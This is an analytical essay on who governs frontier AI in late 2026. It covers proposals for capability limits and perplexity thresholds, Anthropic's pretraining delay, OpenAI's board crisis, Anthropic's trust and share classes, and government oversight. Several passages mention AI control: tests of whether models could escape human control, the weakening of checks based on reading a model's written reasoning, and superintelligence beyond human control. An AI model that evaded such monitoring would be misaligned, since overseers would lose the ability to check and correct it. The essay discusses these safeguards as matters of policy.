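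Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, and the White House accord later that month encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Amodei warned that companies would need government help to agree on standards and limits, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

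Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but did not want Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to be in charge of slowing it. He argued that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what is profitable. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown agreed then might have preserved the company's lead. That possibility is a good reason to let somebody else set the terms, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

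### A ceiling based on prediction

In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure progress so that developers could agree on limits. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p over every token in the text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

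Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, which the original ChatGPT used, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Each of these seemingly small steps brought abilities that nobody could predict from the score. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

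He wants developers to commit to a first limit that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and he expects the main ways of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve. One possible condition for crossing the limit would be having a successor to this method. He did not say where the limit should be or when it should start.

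Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses in the measure. Companies train and test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. The best achievable score is unknown, and near it a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI also thought different companies' scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

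The point about reasoning is a particular problem for a limit based on perplexity. A developer that had promised not to go below a certain score could focus on methods that the score misses, and its models would become more dangerous while it kept its promise. Easy substitutes helped biologists avoid risky experiments, but here they would help companies avoid the rule. The usual alternative, a limit on the computing power used for training, has a similar flaw. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to a measure of computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

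### Two proposals on one day

Altman and Brockman took up Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's statement of 30 November. They proposed that limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people should loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They also warned, as quoted in Mint, that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The same fear appears in the dispute over handing authority to machines.

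OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They wanted shared standards so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one. Constantin noticed that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they also left open what role governments should have.

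Amodei had published his proposals for legislation a few hours earlier, and they fill some of these gaps. He had already asked in June for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November outline goes further. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its five parts:

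- Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Evaluators inside the companies would check the safeguards as the work went on.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next would become law.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards did not match.

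The last item closely resembles what OpenAI proposed on the same day. The main difference is that Amodei would give a regulator the power to say no, while Altman and Brockman wrote mostly about standards shared by developers. The convention on biological weapons suggests how much that difference could matter.

### What rivals and outsiders can see

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards. How hard this problem is to fix depends on what the companies want. If each would rather hold back along with its rivals than race ahead of them, it only needs to see that they are holding back, much as players in the weakest-link game work hard once they expect the others to. If a company would rather race while the others wait, inspectors must be able to catch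 it and someone must be able to punish it. Altman and Brockman describe OpenAI as the first kind of company, but nobody outside can confirm that, and a company of the second kind would have good reason to say the same.

Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can now see. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. Relying on whistleblowers is reasonable, since a defector exposed Biopreparat, but that exposure took more than 15 years.

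Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already listed the decision to postpone pretraining "for more than a month" among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October, and companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches concedes that something probably did move. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to working on alignment and security. The best argument for having evaluators with an employee's access is that they could check both claims in an afternoon.

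Some parts of AI development would be easier to monitor than a germ laboratory. Training a frontier model takes very large data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. But outsiders can't tell from the building whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Theft is also a greater danger than it was with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union stole American designs and still needed years to build the plants, whereas somebody who steals a finished model only needs enough computers to run it. Preventing such theft was one purpose of Anthropic's delay.

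### Weeks of delay and months of lead

People who think AI can be steered can point out that two of the leading companies stopped work they were free to continue, and that one of them did so before anything had gone wrong. Determinists can reply that all these pauses were short and that the companies kept selling. Anthropic's delay doesn't affect its current models, and the company released new versions of two of them on 9 November. It therefore gives up little by pausing for now, just as South Korea gave up little by doing without a bomb while an ally protected it. Anthropic will lose more later if a rival's next model is ready first.

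Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in so close a race, and says that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but it is very little compared with what he says safety needs. The whole field would have to take nearly nine such delays to gain one year, the lower end of what he hoped for in September. The legal wait he proposes would add more. If every new generation of models had to wait 60 to 90 days, and developers could not make up the time elsewhere, gaining a year would take four to six generations.

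One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn, and suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese developers catching up. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down when doing so carried the least risk of falling behind, which fits the determinists' account fairly well.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost it a significant part of its several-month lead. Even so, by September Karpf was describing the company as the one winning the race. One case can't show that companies can always be cautious without falling behind, but it suggests that they may exaggerate how quickly caution would put them behind.

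Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's good example makes up for its part in the race. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices, but admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to rush towards superintelligence as well as to be more careful, and he thinks even its own standards are far too low. On this view, a leader who delays one model by six weeks offsets only a little of the speed-up caused by years of competing.

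What happens in January will be a better test than anything the companies have written. If pretraining starts on schedule, both sides can cite the delay as evidence. If Amodei is not satisfied with the safeguards and keeps his promise to wait longer while a competitor moves ahead, determinists will find that decision much harder to explain.

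## Who holds final authority inside AI companies

Final authority in a company lies with whoever can remove the chief executive, and with whoever can change the rules for doing so. Suppose that in January Amodei extends Anthropic's delay and a competitor then releases a much better model. Shareholders may want to replace him with someone less patient. Or suppose he goes ahead, and many of his own researchers think the safeguards are too weak. In either case, his decision stands only if nobody can overrule or replace him. Charters determine who has the right to remove a chief executive or change the rules, but the best evidence on who has the power comes from OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

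### Five days at OpenAI

Altman, Musk, Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors but remained under the nonprofit's board. The directors chose their own successors and had no duty to increase investors' profits. Altman helped design this arrangement, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that the board could fire him and he thought this was important.

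On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman then resigned. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public.

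Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) put the number who made the threat at 700 out of 770. Sutskever was one of them, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board gave in and Altman returned. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

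Nobody had legally overruled the board. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board, and Altman owned no shares in the company. The directors had the right to keep him out and run what remained of the company.

### Why the board gave way

Within three days, OpenAI's employees had lost their leader and been given an outsider in his place, and about nine in ten of them had said they would leave and follow Altman. This appears to show unusually strong charismatic authority.

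But the number of signatures probably exaggerates employees' loyalty to Altman. Signing early took some courage, but once several hundred colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked working in a nearly empty company and looking disloyal if Altman came back. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss him, so signing didn't require much faith in Altman.

The employees also had a lot of money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Microsoft said it would hire everyone and match their pay, so they risked little by threatening to leave. In Hermalin's model, followers believe a leader who makes a sacrifice. OpenAI's staff had not yet sacrificed anything, so their letter is weaker evidence of what they believed.

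The third explanation is that the board never made its case. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had provided no written evidence for their allegations, although some existed. Sutskever later testified that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified this year that Altman had misled them. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Employees might have agreed with either side if they had seen the evidence, but they had to judge a leader they knew on an accusation without details.

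Money and Microsoft's offer probably explain most of the revolt's scale, because 700 people can credibly threaten to leave only if somebody will hire them all. The board's silence helps explain why so few people defended the board. Loyalty to Altman presumably mattered most in the first day or two, when people had to act before they knew what others would do. Loyalty is the hardest of the three to measure, since nearly everything loyal employees did that week was also in their financial interest.

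### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and may override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians can do too much as well as too little. People who doubt that such boards can restrain a company usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all want profits. But guardians also answer to nobody, and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, so little stops them from making a bad mistake.

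Fried and Reiter know of only one company before OpenAI that tried this with a mission sharply at odds with its investors' interests. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

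Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did something similar. The directors nearly wiped out the investors and, if they wanted to make the company safer, may have made it less safe. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had challenged him left, and Sutskever and other leading researchers later started competing companies.

This part of the argument assumes the directors acted partly for the sake of safety. The law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety did not cause it. A board might still reasonably think it can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it. The evidence from Unilever is also weaker than it looks. The company lost billions in market value during the dispute, but its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 over an unpopular attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

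Fried and Reiter call the guardians in both companies "fully insulated" because investors had no legal means of dismissing them, yet both groups lost. Unilever found a way around one, and the employees and Microsoft forced out most of the other. Perhaps the guardians had too little power, or used it without finding allies. With only two cases, it is hard to say which.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

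In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have lost that control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

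Under the restructuring OpenAI completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. It can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block the company's actions on safety and security. Fried and Reiter write that the directors must ignore investors' interests on those subjects. On other matters, the directors may still put the mission ahead of profit.

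The foundation appoints the company's board, the board hires and fires the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation is unlikely to correct a mistake the board has made. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. They could legally dismiss Altman at any time, but would then have to deal with employees whose shares are worth far more than in 2023.

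Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. He had given it much of its early money, left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI, a competitor. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, and the new structure remained in place. The verdict settled a dispute between one donor and the company, so it is poor evidence of how well that structure protects anyone else.

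That leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside check. Fried doubts that the terms they set are permanent. He expects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general for changes if it found that its structure put off buyers of its shares, and he considers Altman "quite effective at getting what he wants".

### Anthropic's two special shares

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they designed their company with OpenAI's structure in mind. Time reported that when investors and customers asked in November 2023 whether turmoil like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about its plans, told TheWrap in *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine it happening there.

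The prospectus for the November 2026 listing divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and NDTV Profit describe the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% | Yes |
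| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders, with one vote each, decide by majority how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

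The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote.

Amodei has much less personal control than one might infer from these figures. He has one of seven votes on the founders' share, and any four of the other founders can outvote him.

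### Who could remove Anthropic's chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and this is still true under the new prospectus. The trustees would have to act through the board. With five places on the trust, three trustees make a majority and could replace directors until at least four of the seven were willing to vote to dismiss him.

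The founders couldn't prevent this with their special share, which carries no vote on the trust's seats. Even if the other six founders turned against Amodei, they couldn't remove him without the trust's directors, because the founders elect only three directors, one short of a majority. Public shareholders could only sell their shares. On paper, then, the trust has final authority over who runs the company.

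Zinner notes, however, that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats by itself and would need another director's support for a majority.

Loyalty could also make removal harder. In mid-2026 the board still included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If she voted with him on a full board, four of the other five directors would have to agree to remove him.

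Even if the trustees won the vote, they might face the kind of revolt that OpenAI's board faced, and Anthropic's suppliers would matter as much as its staff. Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of the company but have no ordinary vote, much as Microsoft had none at OpenAI. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and relies on suppliers for some of the finance. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, but adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Trustees who wanted to dismiss Amodei would be wise to write down their reasons and speak to these companies first.

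### Who could weaken the trust

The power to remove a chief executive matters little if someone can revoke it first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the Yale law professor John Morley and colleagues, describes the original ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The required majority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

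Critics focused on the last of these routes. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter call the same provision a "kill switch" and approve of it, at least for investors. They think trustees who know investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions, but concede that these trustees are also more likely to do too little. In May they noted that the full details were not public.

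The listing may have changed who can abolish the trust. If the old rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the required majority, outside shareholders could not abolish the trust without the founders, because they have only about 39 per cent of the general vote. The founders would also need some of the other votes, but perhaps not many. They would need about one in seven if the rule required two-thirds of the vote, and roughly three in five if it required 85 per cent.

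If only Class A shares counted, nearly unanimous outsiders could reach three-quarters without the founders, who own about 22 per cent of those shares. The trust is therefore a check on the founders only if the rule makes it hard for them to change the trust's powers, and the 50.1 per cent figure alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. But such provisions mostly specify what directors should weigh, and the trust matters because it can replace directors who weigh it badly.

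### Zuckerberg, Musk and the votes that nobody can outnumber

Meta has no equivalent of the trust. Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes, according to Benzinga, although *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) puts his stake at less than 15 per cent of the shares. His share of the votes is larger because each of his special shares has ten votes. Someone who owned 13.5 per cent of a company in such shares would have about 61 per cent of the votes if all other shares had one vote each. Meta's board has the right to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can replace the board.

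Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. In 2025 he had about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes, and the company has since gone public on terms that give him extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this concentration of power in one man with Anthropic's plan to share it among seven. Replacing Musk against his will would be about as hard as replacing the head of Meta.

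Google is different because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes in its parent company but don't run it. They can replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has no controlling vote of his own. Among the five leading frontier developers, founders with extra votes can therefore protect their own position if they are chief executive, and can protect or dismiss the chief executive if someone else is.

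### For and against founder control

The argument for these arrangements is that shareholders can punish a company for doing the right thing. A careful developer may have to delay a profitable model, turn down customers or spend heavily on safety research that will never earn anything. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that it might make decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who could replace the board might block such decisions. Anthropic announced its latest delay 11 days after going public, which would have taken courage from a board that feared its new shareholders. But the shares rose that day, so this protection has not yet been seriously tested.

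Investors seem willing to accept such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that since 1980 technology companies with multiple classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class had trailed by 2.4. But founders can demand extra votes mainly when investors are desperate to buy, so the companies that have them are probably the most promising ones. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder's judgement declines.

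In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that this is when such shares do the most damage, because the founder still has strong reasons to keep control. Their main example was Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while people close to him disputed in court whether he was mentally competent.

A leader who is protected from shareholders' greed can also ignore their good advice. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and Zuckerberg could defeat any of their proposals alone. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. The shareholders' proposals might have changed little even with more votes behind them.

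A small stake can make the problem better or worse, depending on the founder. Amodei owns roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his stake. If a decision cost shareholders $10 billion, his share of the loss would be about $200 million, most of it money he intends to give away. This leaves him freer than most chief executives to put safety ahead of profit, but it also means he bears very little of the financial cost of a mistake. The founders can keep their say over the special share even if they give away 98 per cent of their own shares.

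Shared control should reduce the danger of one founder's errors. If seven people are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 71 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's founders are hardly independent. They all left OpenAI together, two are brother and sister, and some have known each other for more than a decade. They may catch each other's small mistakes and still share a large one, such as the belief that a careful company should keep competing.

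People on either side of this argument can have little confidence in shareholders. Someone can want to keep a safety decision away from investors and still want some other body to be able to reverse it. Meta and SpaceX protect their founders from investors but have no such body. Anthropic's trust is an attempt to keep safety decisions away from investors while leaving them reversible, so the trust's independence from the founders matters more than the size of the founders' vote.

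### Rules that outlast the people who wrote them

Max Weber's idea of routinization, in which authority gradually moves from a person to an office, helps to explain what Anthropic is attempting. Weber observed that this happens whether a leader's followers look for a successor with the same signs of a gift, accept the leader's own choice, let the closest disciples choose, or pass the position down by inheritance.

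This process has barely begun for the founders' share. Anthropic justifies the share in its prospectus by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a claim about seven particular people. Nobody can take over the share by winning an election or passing a test, and it ends with the group. Weber would have recognised this as charismatic authority in legal form. The share restrains each founder, since four others can outvote any one of them, but it entrenches the group against everyone else.

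The trust is much closer to an office. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and Anthropic says they consult the company. They must also notify a board committee whose members include Daniela Amodei. Consultation doesn't give the company a veto, but trustees who owe their places to one another and hear regularly from the founders could come to share the founders' views.

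The rules will become stricter for the founders' successors once most of the founders have left. The founders' share will lapse, and a future chief executive will have no allies holding 50.1 per cent of the vote. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders can vote on only about a third of it each year. Leaders who write their own constitutions often bind their successors more tightly than themselves, but that is awkward here because Amodei expects the most dangerous decisions within a few years, while he and his colleagues are still in charge.

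The trust's ability to bind them before then also depends on who serves on it and whether its seats are filled. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, described the trust's progress in a mid-2026 comment. In April Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed a majority of the board. In May one of those directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. Kingston also wrote that none of the trustees seemed to have much expertise in keeping AI under human control. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was a leading researcher on that subject, but he left the trust in 2024. At the time of the listing, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist, and the fifth seat was empty.

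## What presidents, legislatures and treaties decide about AI

A government can take a technology away from whoever controls it, no matter how founders have arranged the voting rights in their companies. In 1946 the United States took control of atomic energy away from its Army. That same year it tried and failed to put the technology under international control.

### Atomic energy in 1946

After Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on a powerful commission for atomic energy. Oppenheimer supported it at first, but many scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it, and Congress passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, the Army handed its plants, laboratories and bombs to five civilian commissioners, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. Private companies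 could run the plants under contract, but they couldn't own the plants or the bomb material made there.

The Act took atomic weapons out of military hands and left the largest decisions about them to the president, though a joint committee of Congress supervised the commission. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners also advised against it. President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. The commission later had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress split it up in 1974 after critics complained that the two jobs conflicted.

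International control began with a report that Oppenheimer did much to shape. In March 1946 a group working for the State Department proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national plant from a military one, but if no country was allowed such a plant, the existence of one would prove a violation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that violators should face swift punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working.

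The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, a ban on the bombs first and controls afterwards, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Under the plan, Soviet leaders would have had to open their territory and stop their own work while the Americans still had a monopoly. They also expected the Americans and their allies to outvote them on the new authority. Stalin was already building a bomb, so a better-worded offer probably would not have changed his mind.

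Any plan to control AI internationally is likely to run into the same dispute over who acts first. The leading country will want proof of compliance before it gives up its lead, and the follower will want the lead gone before it lets inspectors in. Domestic control could also be harder for AI than it was for the atomic bomb in 1946, because the US government paid for the bomb and owned it from the start, while private investors have paid for frontier AI.

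### Three kinds of public authority over AI

As of December 2026, governments exercise authority over AI mainly through presidents' personal influence, statutes passed by legislatures, and agreements between states.

| | Who decides | Who can check the decision | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Auditors and committees at each company | No legal penalty |
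| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The EU's Court of Justice | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales, or an order to withdraw the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials, within limits the legislature set | The courts | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US–China dialogue | The two presidents | Each country's own institutions | It places no duties on companies |

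### The president as guardrail

In September, US President Donald Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Trump was claiming charismatic authority, although his office also gives him legal powers.

About two weeks later, he and executives from the five leading American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then check the monitoring too, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the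 problems get fixed.

The accord commits every leading American developer to outside scrutiny, which some of them had avoided. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. At Meta, the independent committee would be part of a board that Zuckerberg can replace. The signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law, but for now Trump calls the accord morally binding.

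A president can pressure a company without any law. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but had reinstated him by 23 November after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance, neither of whom had a vote on the board. A president could presumably use the same influence to make a developer stop a dangerous training run.

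But companies also influence the president. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), Huang was also advising Trump on AI in October.

Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to the same report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is not a conventional regulator. Its task is to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, and a similar combination caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the force has 120 days, until around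 the start of February, to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's proper role.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate cases involving AI and recommend which to pursue, and that prosecutors may have to notify it before seeking charges. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These arrangements let a few officials close to the president make more of the government's decisions about AI.

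The main change since October is who can check them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they will run the committees, which can summon executives and officials to testify. Passing a law the president opposes is much harder, because Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Even if everybody voted and all the Democrats agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

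### What statutes can enforce

The European Union has the broadest powers over developers. Since August 2026 its executive body, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. A developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they do little about a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only internally. The Commission may also be reluctant to withdraw a model because that would hurt European customers.

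New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. For the company in the example, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.002 per cent of yearly sales, so the information the law brings out will probably matter more than its penalties. Illinois has passed a law requiring the outside audits that companies only promise under the White House accord. Audits are much more useful if the company can't choose a friendly auditor or ignore a bad report.

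The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them, and that December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. None of the administration's main attempts has been a statute. Lawsuits might still have an effect without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were undecided, though it may have had other reasons.

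Companies reasonably complain about conflicting rules. At a 1 December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the industry lobbyist Matt Schruers said that such rules cost smaller companies the most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended the states as places to test different approaches. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks matter most for frontier AI.

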